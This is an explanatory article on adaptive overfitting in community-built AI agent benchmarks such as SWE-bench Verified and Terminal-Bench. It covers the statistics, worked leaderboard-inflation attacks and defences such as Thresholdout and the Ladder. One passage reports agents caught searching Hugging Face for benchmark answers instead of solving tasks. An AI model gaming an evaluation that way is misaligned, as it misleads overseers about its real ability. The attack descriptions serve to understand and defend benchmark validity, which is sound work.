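# Adaptive Overfitting in Community-Built Agent Benchmarks

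## Why a benchmark score can exceed an agent's real ability

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to measure how often an agent succeeds. Companies use the results to choose models, and researchers cite them as evidence of progress. Many agent benchmarks are public projects in which volunteers write or repair the tasks, outside teams enter their agents, and everyone can see the scores. Teams then use those scores to design their next entries. An agent designed around earlier results on a set of tasks will usually do better on those tasks than on new ones of the same kind. This gap is called adaptive overfitting, and it can appear even when nobody cheats and no answers leak.

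The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes machine learning benchmarking in a few steps: split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, rank the models on the test set, and let their builders compete. These steps don't prevent builders from studying the ranking before they build again.

### Agents, tasks and leaderboards

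An agent consists of a language model and a harness. The harness, which many developers call a "scaffold", is the software around the model: the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let it act over many steps. In a typical loop, the model proposes a command and the harness runs it and returns the output, repeating until the model declares the job finished. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the harness and model together.

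Much of an agent's score can come from its harness. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of programming tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that nine harnesses using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 63.4% on the same 500 tasks. The teams behind those entries also differed in effort, so the spread doesn't measure harness quality alone. But it helps explain why outside teams compete on the harness, which they can change without training a model.

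A task is one item in the benchmark. It consists of an instruction, an environment in which the agent works, and a grader (the tests, rules or judge that decide whether the agent solved the task).

Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that an agent carries out at the command line, such as building the Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having a written instruction, a container (a sealed, reproducible software environment), a test suite and a reference solution.

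SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each made from a resolved issue, typically a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code, which it must edit to resolve the issue. The grader then runs tests that the agent never saw. The agent's edit must fix the tests that failed before the original human fix and passed after it, without breaking tests that passed both before and after. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators chose the 500 tasks after 93 software developers screened 1,699 candidates for vague issues and unfair tests.

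Both sets are small for machine learning, and cost is one likely reason. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, or just under $2 per run. The total cost multiplies with the number of tasks, models and repetitions.

A leaderboard ranks agents by the share of tasks they solved. A community-built benchmark has contributed tasks, contributed submissions, public results, or any combination of these. Outsiders have contributed to Terminal-Bench from the start. In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) thanked 100 GitHub contributors and a chat community of 1,000, and said the community had found faults in several of the original tasks. According to the Terminal-Bench release notes (2026), user reports led to many of the repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks.

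The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from GitHub's archives rather than from volunteers, but outside individuals and teams submit the entries. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes how they submit them by pull request, a proposed change to the project's public files. The maintainers also publish the verdict on every task for every entry. Scores, ranks, per-task verdicts and logs are all feedback, meaning anything an evaluation reveals about a submission.

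### A benchmark is a sample

Most people read an agent's score on 89 terminal tasks as evidence of how it would do on other tasks. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) made this reading precise by treating the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. An agent's true score is its expected success rate on new tasks from that population, and the published score is an estimate of it.

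With n independently drawn tasks and a true score of p, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of its miss) is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For an agent with a true score of 50%, the standard error is 5.3 percentage points on 89 tasks and 2.2 points on 500. So an agent that would solve half of all conceivable terminal tasks could easily score 45% or 55% on Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks, and about one time in twenty it would score below 40% or above 60%.

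The population of tasks is an idealisation. For SWE-bench Verified, it is the issues from those 12 projects that would pass the same screening. The benchmark's 500 tasks are not a purely random sample of these, because OpenAI kept as many of the hardest tasks as possible and sampled the rest. Terminal-Bench's population is harder to define, but it is something like the tasks that the same contributors might have written and the same reviewers accepted. Some such population is necessary because a score can only be too high relative to how the agent would score across it.

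Luck can raise an agent's score in two ways. The tasks may happen to suit the agent, or the agent, whose behaviour varies from run to run, may happen to succeed where it would usually fail. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Averaging repeated runs reduces this variation between runs, but not the luck in the choice of tasks. In Miller's example, where the agent's probability of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, reruns can remove at most two thirds of the variance, and only more tasks will reduce the rest.

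### The best of a hundred equal agents

The bias comes from choosing an agent by its score. An agent chosen in advance has no such bias, because the errors in its score average out to zero.

If 100 agents each have a true score of 50% and independent errors, and each runs once on 89 tasks, their scores will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer should score about 13 points too high. Its leaderboard score would be about 63%, or 56 tasks solved, when its true score predicts 44 or 45. With 500 tasks, the standard deviation falls to 2.24 points and the expected excess to about 5.6 points. On a fresh set of tasks, the winner's expected score would be 50% again.

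Reporting the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, an effect called selection bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decisions based on uncertain estimates of value. In its smallest example, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options have equal worth, but the best-looking one appears 0.85 standard deviations too good. The inflation rises slowly with the number of entrants, reaching 2.5 standard deviations for a hundred. It also falls slowly with the number of tasks, and a benchmark needs about four times as many tasks to halve it.

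Real leaderboards show far less inflation than 13 points. Real entrants differ in ability, so a lucky weak agent seldom overtakes a strong one. Their errors are also correlated. Liu and colleagues found that the ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their results differ on only 164 of the 500 tasks. Luck that all agents share raises or lowers their scores together and gives none of them an advantage. If the errors of each pair of agents have correlation ρ, the winner's expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve the 13 points.

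In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much selecting the top scorer inflates the winning score. They resampled the tasks of real benchmarks many times, ranked the agents again each time, and recorded how far the winner's score in the resample exceeded its score on the full set. For SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and two leaders tied at 79.2%, they estimated an inflation of 0.9 points. A simulation with known true scores, fitted to the same leaderboard, gave 1.4 points. On two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each, the estimates were 3.1 and 3.9 points.

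They also ran a check that depends less on modelling. They ranked the entries on a random half of the tasks, then rescored the leader on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's score differed between the two halves by 2.4 points on average, though halving a benchmark makes the bias about 1.4 times as large.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point inflation that Xu and colleagues estimated. Keeping the tasks secret would not have prevented this inflation, because sampling noise and a ranking are enough to produce it.

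### What adaptation adds

In the example, all hundred agents existed before anyone saw a score. On a public leaderboard, the next team sees which agent is winning, takes its design and tries to improve it. But the winner may well be no better than the agents ranked near it. When Liu and colleagues compared adjacent entries in the top thirty of SWE-bench Verified task by task, they found no statistically significant difference in any of the 29 pairs.

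Suppose the winner at 63% was lucky only in which tasks the benchmark contains. Its design happens to suit 56 of the 89 tasks, and it solves the same 56 on every run. Now 100 new entries start from the winner's code, and each makes one change to the harness. On a random tenth of all tasks, inside and outside the benchmark, the change replaces the old outcome with the result of a coin toss. Every variant therefore still has a true score of 50%.

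Most variants score lower than the first winner. A change affects about nine of the 89 tasks. The winner was solving five or six of those, and coin tosses will solve only four or five on average. But the best of the hundred variants gains about four tasks, reaching about 60 of 89, or 67%. If the second hundred had been unrelated agents, the best of all 200 would have reached only about 65% on average. The variants do better because they start with most of the first winner's luck, and selecting the best of them adds more. A third round would start from 67%, and there is a mathematical theory of how fast the error can grow over many rounds.

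Adaptive overfitting occurs when an agent scores above its true score because earlier results on the same tasks guided its design. It may need a different remedy from selection bias. Xu and colleagues' correction for selection bias uses published results, but it assumes a fixed pool of entrants, and they list adaptive submissions among the biases it may not remove.

Developers choose what to fix by reading the logs of failed tasks, and many of their fixes raise the true score as well as the public one. For example, a harness that stops a hung command after a minute helps on many kinds of tasks, while a line in the prompt about one task's unusual file format helps on that task and perhaps no others. If each change turns one failure into a success, both raise the public score by the same amount.

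To tell whether a change improves an agent's general ability or only its score on the tasks used in development, developers need a holdout, a set of tasks used only for measurement. The tasks whose results guide the changes form the search set. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that used this division. Software revised a harness using results from 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the revised harness brought no significant gain on 34 others.

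### Other reasons why a score misleads

Scores also go wrong for reasons that do not depend on adaptation, and the word "overfitting" often serves for all of them. Besides selection bias, the main ones are these:

- Contamination: the model's training data contain benchmark tasks or their solutions, a likely problem, in OpenAI's view, for any benchmark that draws on public GitHub projects.
- Answers found during the run: Kapoor and colleagues caught agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task.
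- Selective reporting: a team evaluates many versions of its agent and publishes only the best result.
- Faulty graders: the tests reject good work or accept bad work, so the score may err in either direction. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports material flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that its engineers audited because a strong model kept failing them.
- A task population unlike real use: the score may be right about its own population and still be a poor guide to practice. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe that benchmark as limited to simple bug fixes in familiar projects, and *TerminalWorld* (2026) makes a similar complaint about terminal tasks. Fresh tasks from the same population would not correct this error, since the true score itself is then the wrong target.

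## How repeated scores reveal a test set

The theory of adaptive overfitting is part of adaptive data analysis, the study of what happens when someone queries one dataset repeatedly and chooses each question based on the last answer. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) set up the model that most later work uses in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. An organiser holds n items drawn independently from a population. An analyst, who can't see the items, asks for the population average of some quantity between 0 and 1. The organiser returns an estimate, and the analyst uses it to choose the next question. The organiser succeeds if, over k questions, every estimate is within ε of the true average.

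A leaderboard fits this model. The items are tasks, and submitting an agent amounts to asking what share of the task population it would solve. The organiser normally answers with the share of the n benchmark tasks that the agent solved.

### When the agents come first

Suppose that k agents exist before anyone draws the tasks. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. For an agent with a true score of p and a benchmark score of s,

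Pr(|s − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n).

The chance that at least one of the k scores strays this far is at most the sum of the k separate chances. This step, the union bound, gives a limit of 2k·e^(−2ε²n). To keep the chance of any such error below δ, the organiser needs

n ≥ ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²).

About log(k)/ε² tasks are enough to score k agents to within ε of their true values, so the number of tasks needed grows slowly as agents are added. Keeping every error to at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 tasks for one agent, 1,659 for a hundred and 2,580 for ten thousand. The guarantee includes the top-scoring agent, so it also limits selection bias. On 500 tasks, the scores of 201 agents would all be within 9.5 points of their true values with 95% confidence.

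Hoeffding's inequality requires the tasks to be a random sample that is independent of each agent. On a live leaderboard, agent t depends on scores 1 to t − 1, and those scores depend on the tasks. Because its developer responded to those scores, agent t is more likely to solve the benchmark's tasks than fresh ones. The inequality therefore fails for agent t. The union bound is still valid, but the individual probabilities it adds are now unknown.

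One can repair the proof by counting every agent the developer might have submitted. Suppose the developer has a fixed rule for turning past scores into the next agent. A score on n tasks takes one of n + 1 values, so k scores can lead to at most (n + 1)^k different agents. The rule fixes all of these agents before anyone draws the tasks, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each. But the number of tasks needed depends on the logarithm of the number of agents, which is now k·ln(n + 1), so it grows roughly in proportion to k. With 200 scores on 500 tasks, the repaired proof allows errors of more than 100 points, so it rules out no possible error.

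### An attack with 200 random routers

That growth is not just a weakness of the proof. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on classification contests in which a contestant submits random answers, notes which ones score better than chance and combines them by majority vote. Hardt's notebook *The Leaderboard Problem* has a variant that randomly mixes two existing solutions. The same idea works with agents.

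Suppose agents A and B each have a true score of 50%, and each solves 250 of a benchmark's 500 tasks. Both solve 150 of the tasks, both fail another 150, and exactly one of them solves each of the remaining 200. Each agent gives the same result on every run. The organiser keeps the grader secret and publishes only total scores.

A router is a small program that reads a task and decides which agent should handle it. The attacker writes and submits 200 routers that choose between agents A and B at random, for instance by hashing the instruction text. If the benchmark accepts finished work, the attacker can mix saved outputs from A and B without rerunning either agent.

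On the 200 disputed tasks, a random router makes 100 correct choices on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ¼), or 7.07. The rest of its score is fixed, so a score of 51.4%, or 257 tasks, means that it chose correctly on 107 disputed tasks.

The attacker now inverts every router that scored below 50%, so that it sends A's tasks to B and B's tasks to A. A router with 93 right choices becomes one with 107. A normal variable is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean, which is 5.6 tasks here. So after the inversions the routers average 105.6 right choices, or 52.8% of the disputed tasks.

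Finally, the routers vote on each task. The attacker drew them independently, so each disputed task receives 200 independent votes, and each vote is right with probability 0.528. The number of right votes averages 105.6, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. The right agent gets a majority about 77% of the time. Another 4% of the time the vote is tied, and a coin toss settles half of those ties correctly. The combined router is right on about 79% of the disputed tasks (157 or 158 of them, instead of 100).

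This adds about 57.5 solved tasks and raises the benchmark score from 50% to 61.5%. On fresh tasks, the combined router's choice between two equally good agents is still no better than chance, so its true score is 50%.

Only the last submission, the combined router, depended on any score. The attacker could have registered the first 200 routers in advance, and the luckiest of them would have scored only about 3.9 points too high. The 9.5-point guarantee for 201 fixed agents would easily have covered an error that size, but it doesn't apply to the combined router.

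With k routers and m disputed tasks, the share of right choices is approximately

Φ(√(2k/(πm))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Twenty routers would add 4 points and 800 would add nearly 18, out of a possible 20. While k is small compared with m, the inflation is about √(km)/(πn). If the two agents disagree on a constant share of tasks, it therefore grows in proportion to √(k/n). Voting is effective because the surplus of right votes grows in proportion to k, while the random scatter grows only as √k.

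Blum and Hardt discard the below-average submissions instead of inverting them. In this example, that would bring the combined router's score to about 71%. They prove that their attack achieves a gain of order √(k/n) even if each published score is off by up to 1/√n, so modest rounding does not prevent it. In their simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The final submission scored far better than chance on those 4,000 and about 50% on the other 8,000.

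More detailed scores reveal the answers faster. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, attacked the first stage of a cancer-screening contest on the competition site Kaggle. The contest scored entries by log loss, which also depends on how confident each prediction is. By choosing the predictions carefully, Whitehill could work out several hidden labels from one score. Repeating this in batches produced a perfect score and fourth place among 848 contestants. A count of solved tasks out of 500 carries at most about nine bits, so an attacker needs many more submissions to learn as much. If per-task verdicts were published, the 200 routers would be unnecessary, because the verdicts show which agent solved which task.

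### How many tasks are enough?

If an organiser reports exact scores, they need on the order of k/ε² tasks to protect against every possible developer, which is no better than setting aside fresh tasks for each submission. The survey *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) puts the error of using fresh tasks each time at √(k·log(k)/n), since each submission gets only n/k tasks.

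Dwork and colleagues found that if organisers add a suitable amount of random noise to each published score, the number of tasks needed grows with √k instead of k. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) reduced this to about √k/ε². Dwork and colleagues also showed that about r·log(k)/ε² tasks suffice when submissions come in r rounds and no agent depends on scores from its own round. This is far fewer tasks when there are few rounds, and the router attack has only two. An organiser who knows when each round begins can achieve this by using a new set of tasks for each.

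Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient method can correctly answer many more than n³ adaptive questions using a test set of n items. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to the order of n². Both results rest on a standard cryptographic assumption. Steinke and Ullman also proved a version without this assumption, which applies even to organisers with unlimited computing power if the items are complex enough.

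The analyst knows the population and encrypts each question so that the organiser can read it only for the items in the sample. From the answers, the analyst gradually learns which items those are. The method comes from tracing pirated films, where a distributor gives each viewer a differently watermarked copy and uses the illegal copies to work out who leaked them. Once the analyst has identified the sample, they ask a last question about a property that those items have and the rest of the population lacks. The equivalent agent would solve every benchmark task and fail all other tasks.

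For more than a decade, a gap remained between what organisers could achieve and what these theorems ruled out. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues nearly closed it in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026). Their method needs about √k/ε + 1/ε² items, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It splits the sample into blocks and gives the items in most blocks adjustable weights, instead of reporting the plain average over the sample. It then compares the blocks' answers, and when two neighbouring blocks disagree, it changes the weights to bring their answers closer.

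The table leaves out constants, and the last two rows also leave out logarithmic factors.

| Agents and scores | Tasks needed for error ε | Growth when k rises from 200 to 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents fixed in advance, exact scores | log(k)/ε² | 1.9 times |
| Adaptive agents, exact scores | k/ε² | 100 times |
| Adaptive agents, fresh tasks for each | k·log(k)/ε² | 187 times |
| Adaptive agents in r rounds | r·log(k)/ε² | 1.9 times, if r stays the same |
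| Adaptive agents, noisy scores | √k/ε² | 10 times |
| Adaptive agents, the 2026 method | √k/ε + 1/ε² | at most 10 times |

All of these rates assume that the organiser draws the tasks independently. Real tasks are often related, as when several issues in SWE-bench Verified come from the same project. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) notes that theorists understand correlated data much less well. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, cite a recent proof that correlation can lower the limit from the order of n² questions to the order of n.

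Cohen and colleagues also showed that any method without randomness fails after about n·log(n) questions from an analyst with unlimited computing power. Such an analyst can simulate the organiser's reply for every possible sample and always find a question whose answer rules out at least a tenth of the samples still possible. This matters less for leaderboards because, against an analyst with realistic computing power, the organiser can extract a few random bits from the sample itself and stretch them into as many pseudorandom bits as the noise requires.

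### Why less information means less error

The methods that beat exact scoring limit how much the published scores reveal about the particular tasks in the benchmark. The easiest way to measure this is to count bits, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) do in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If everything a developer has learned from the benchmark fits into b bits, there are at most 2^b possible histories of feedback. A fixed rule can turn these into at most 2^b agents. The union bound over those agents gives an error of at most

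√((b·ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

On 500 tasks, with 95% confidence, the bound is 6.1 points for a developer who has learned nothing, 10.3 points for one who has learned 10 bits, and 37.7 points for one who has learned 200 bits. The router attack uses one bit from each of 200 scores: whether the router did better or worse than average. It gained 11.5 points, well below the 37.7-point bound.

However, the length of the feedback can overstate what it reveals, because a very noisy score may have many digits and still give a developer almost no information about the tasks. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, therefore use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the mutual information between the choice of agent and the scores on a benchmark of n tasks is I nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the chosen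 agent's score is too high by at most √(I/(2n)) on average. The information from successive steps adds up, so an organiser could set a limit in advance on the total revealed over the life of the benchmark.

Random subsampling also limits mutual information. In *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Blanc (2023) considers an organiser who answers each question using a few randomly chosen items and allows only a small number of possible answers. With one item per question and yes-or-no answers, adaptivity adds little error until the number of questions approaches the order of n, the number of test items. The guarantee becomes useless at around n² questions.

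The square-root improvement came from differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed to protect individuals in databases. In its simplest form, it requires that replacing any one item in the sample changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^γ, where γ is small. For a benchmark, this means that no single task can influence the feedback much.

This limits overfitting because, if the organiser had replaced a benchmark task x with a fresh task z, any given feedback would have been almost as likely, and so the developer would have been almost as likely to build any given agent. But x would then have been a fresh task for that agent. The agent's average chance of solving x in the real benchmark is therefore at most e^γ times its chance of solving a fresh task. The same holds for every task in the benchmark. With γ = 0.05, an agent with a true score of 50%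 would have an expected benchmark score of at most 52.6%.

The argument holds whatever the developer does with the feedback, because processing it cannot reveal more about a task than it already contained. Privacy also weakens slowly, since the total γ over k scores grows only about as fast as √k. To keep the total at γ, the organiser must add noise of about √k/(nγ) to each score. Bassily and colleagues proved that setting γ close to the tolerance ε is enough to keep all k answers accurate. If the noise must also stay below ε, n must be about √k/ε², which is the rate in the table.

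Noise weakens the router attack in the same way. If the organiser adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to every score, the attacker often inverts the wrong routers, and the gain from 200 submissions falls from 11.5 points to about 3.4. But honest teams' scores are then typically off by several points, on a benchmark whose sampling error is already 2.2 points. The reusable holdout and the Ladder, two methods for leaderboards and validation sets, reduce this added error by releasing new information from the held-out data less often.

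### What "worst case" means

The guarantees hold for every analyst, including one who is trying to make the scores inaccurate. The lower bounds show only that some analyst could succeed. Steinke and Ullman's analyst knows the population in advance, which no agent developer does. None of these theorems predicts how much an ordinary team will overfit, and researchers have often measured only mild overfitting on older benchmarks.

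The theory can predict fairly accurately how much error a determined attacker can cause. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) derived improved guarantees for scores with Gaussian noise and compared them with the error from an actual attack on 5,000 items. Even after 50,000 questions, the guaranteed bound and the actual error were within a factor of 2.5. But the guarantees beat simply using fresh items for each question only when both the dataset and the number of questions were large. Most agent benchmarks are far too small for that. With k = 200 submissions on n = 500 tasks, the standard method adds noise of k^(1/4)/√n, or about 17 points before constants, which would make the leaderboard useless.

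The router attacker sees only the scores, whereas developers can also read logs and make fixes that raise the true score. Still, each step of the attack is common practice. Developers try many variants, keep the ones that scored well and combine them. Dwork and colleagues cite a 1983 simulation by the statistician David Freedman, in which an analyst picks the variables that look significant and then fits a regression to the same data. The regression shows strong relationships where none exist, even though the analyst followed a routine procedure in good faith. A team that tunes a router on leaderboard scores runs much the same risk. It can't judge that risk from its own submissions alone, because k counts every result that shaped the router's design, including other teams' published scores and, where the tasks and graders are public, private runs that no leaderboard records.

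## Answering fewer questions: the reusable holdout and the Ladder

Adding noise to every score limits adaptive overfitting, but with only a few hundred tasks the noise would make the ranking unreliable. An organiser can avoid much of this problem by reporting less about each submission. A team that already has a score on public tasks may only need to know whether that score holds up on hidden ones, and a leaderboard may only need to show the best score so far. Most submissions then reveal little about the hidden tasks, so the organiser can use them for longer.

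### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, which they also call the reusable holdout, for an analyst who has full access to a training set but can consult the holdout only through the organiser. On an agent benchmark, the public tasks would serve as the training set and a hidden set as the holdout. The organiser first chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and then handles each submitted agent as follows:

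1. Compute the agent's score on the public tasks and on the hidden set.
2. Add random noise to T, and check whether the two scores differ by more than this noisy threshold.
3. If they don't, return the public score, which the team already knew.
4. If they do, return the hidden score plus fresh noise, and reduce B by one.
5. Once B reaches zero, stop answering.

Suppose T is 4 points. A team whose agent scores 60% on the public tasks and 58% on the hidden ones would normally get back 60%. A team with 66% and 57% would get back a number near 57% and learn that its public score was too high. Without the noise on the threshold, a team could submit agents with slightly different public scores, see where the answer changed, and work out the hidden score.

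Only the large gaps use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted submissions grows more slowly than the square of that size. A team could therefore consult the hidden set almost indefinitely if it rarely overfits the public tasks, but it would soon run out of budget if it tunes hard to them.

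They tested the method on 20,000 synthetic items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and used half of the items as the holdout. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, kept the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and predicted the label by a vote among them. Because the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, yet the analyst measured over 63% on both halves. As in the router attack, the analyst had used the holdout to choose many weak signals and then reused it to measure their combination.

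With Thresholdout and a 4-point threshold, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout in 100 repetitions. The reported accuracy could still be up to 4 points off, because the organiser returns the training accuracy whenever it is that close to the holdout accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak but real signal, enough for about 61% accuracy, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

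These results used a holdout of 10,000 items and looser settings than the proof requires. For 200 submissions, a tolerance of 10 points and a budget of a single overfitted agent, the theorem requires about 1.5 million hidden tasks at 95% confidence. A more basic problem for small benchmarks is that chance alone can produce a large gap between public and hidden scores. With 500 public and 500 hidden tasks, an agent of middling ability that hasn't overfitted would show a gap of more than 4 points about a fifth of the time. With 89 of each, this would happen more than half the time. If the hidden tasks are harder by chance, nearly every submission could use up budget, even if the team hadn't overfitted.

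### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a mechanism that needs no training set and reports only the best score so far. The organiser fixes a step size η. When a submission beats the last published score by more than η, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old score. With a step of 2 points and a published score of 50%, an agent that scores 51.8% leaves the published score unchanged, and one that scores 52.6% raises it to 52%.

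Scores can't exceed 100%, so the organiser publishes at most about 1/η new scores. A list of the submissions that changed the board, with their new scores, records everything that k submissions revealed. This list takes roughly (1/η)·log(k/η) bits, however many submissions failed, so the argument that bounds error by counting bits applies.

A small step lets the board show small improvements, but it also allows more publications and so reveals more. Blum and Hardt balanced the two by setting η to the order of

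(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

and the published score is then, with high probability, within an error of the same order of the best true score so far. The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm. The limits that Hardt, Steinke and Ullman proved don't rule this out, because they concern accurate answers to every question. A team that misses the step gets no estimate of its own agent's score.

No leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n), even for agents fixed in advance. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced the error to about n^(−0.4), closer to this limit, by adding noise to both the comparison and the published score. Hardt also proved that the original Ladder, and any other mechanism that publishes something close to the measured score, can't improve on n^(−1/3). On 500 tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is 12.6 points at n^(−1/3),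 8.3 at n^(−0.4) and 4.5 at the theoretical limit.

The constants weaken the guarantee much further. For 200 submissions on 500 tasks, Blum and Hardt's counting argument bounds the error only to about 43 points, even with the best step size. Reducing that bound to 5 points would take about 300,000 tasks.

The organiser can't easily choose a good step in advance, so Blum and Hardt also gave a version without a tuning parameter. It compares the new submission with the current best item by item and publishes the new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. This suits leaderboards whose top entries solve mostly the same tasks, because items on which two entries agree add almost nothing to the standard error. But one standard error is a weak threshold, equivalent to a significance level of roughly 0.15. Blum and Hardt call their use of the test mainly heuristic,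 because later submissions depend on the data and the method doesn't correct for repeated testing.

They tested this version on both real and hostile submissions. The real ones were 1,785 entries to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, whose public leaderboard was scored on 3,600 items. The Ladder's ranking was nearly the same as Kaggle's, and the few changes in the top ten were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary leaderboard, but it doesn't show whether the Ladder would fix one with serious overfitting.

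The hostile test used the voting attack that inflates exact scores. The error in the Ladder's published score stayed within what the luckiest random submission would be expected to produce. Among equally good random submissions, the nth has a 1-in-n chance of setting a record, so 200 random routers would set only about six records on average. The attacker would therefore have very few votes to combine.

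A more patient attacker can do better when there are few tasks. If a new agent differs from the current best on d tasks and solves g more of them overall, the version without a tuning parameter publishes the new agent's score whenever g² exceeds d. Changing two tasks is therefore enough if the new agent solves both and the current best solved neither. Suppose the attacker knows the 200 tasks on which agents A and B from the router example disagree. The attacker starts with A, routes two more of these tasks to B in each submission, and keeps the change whenever the published score rises. In about a quarter of the pairs, A failed both tasks and B solves both, so 100 submissions would gain about 50 tasks and raise the published score from 50% to 60%.

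*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder overfits severely under a stepwise attack of this kind when the test set is small. It proposes LadderBoot as a remedy, which publishes a score computed on a random resample of the test data. The resampling adds noise about as large as the sampling error, but organisers still have to cap the number of submissions.

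On a leaderboard with many teams, the organiser can run one Ladder for each team, but then a team with several accounts gets several sets of answers, and teams can learn from each other's published scores. Blum and Hardt's more conservative option is to run one Ladder for each rank on the board. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the protection also weakens when a leaderboard ranks agents on several criteria.

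### Pass or fail

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes that the organiser answer only pass or fail instead of returning scores. The developer submits a claim, such as "this agent's true score is above 50%", and a test for deciding it, which the organiser runs on the holdout. The developer can't tell from the answer whether a failed claim was a near miss or a complete failure.

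Failures then cost very little. Consider a developer who stops at the first pass. Until then every answer is "fail", so the developer could in principle have written out the whole sequence beforehand: the first claim, the claim to make if that failed, and so on. A list fixed in advance needs only the usual correction for multiple tests. More generally, if the developer makes at most s claims and stops after k passes, the chance of accepting any false claim is at most

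s^k·p,

where p is the false-positive rate of each test. For standard tests, the necessary holdout size grows as k·log(s). Thresholdout can withstand only about n² overfitted claims, while the Generic Holdout can reject exponentially many, provided that few pass.

With 50 claims, one allowed pass and a 5% overall risk, each test must have a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On 500 tasks, an agent would then have to score about 57% to show that its true score is above 50%. With three allowed passes, it would have to score about 61%. On 89 tasks, it would have to score about 66% even with one allowed pass. Many real but modest improvements would fail the test, and their developers wouldn't find out how close they had come. Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend using a second holdout to measure how strong the confirmed results are.

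### Fifty queries and seven improvements

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduced the Ladder's feedback to a single bit, which shows only whether the new submission beats the best so far. There is no step size, but the run ends after a fixed number of queries or a fixed number of improvements, whichever comes first. The organiser keeps the scores secret until then. AI agents carrying out machine-learning research found models about as good with this feedback as with full scores.

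The bit-counting bound applies again, now with N possible transcripts of feedback in place of 2^b. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score is within

√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

of the true score. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because it has nothing to beat. At the j-th improvement, the developer's feedback therefore amounts to knowing when the other j − 1 occurred. With a limit of T queries, there are at most C(T − 1, j − 1) possibilities, the number of ways to choose j − 1 positions out of T − 1.

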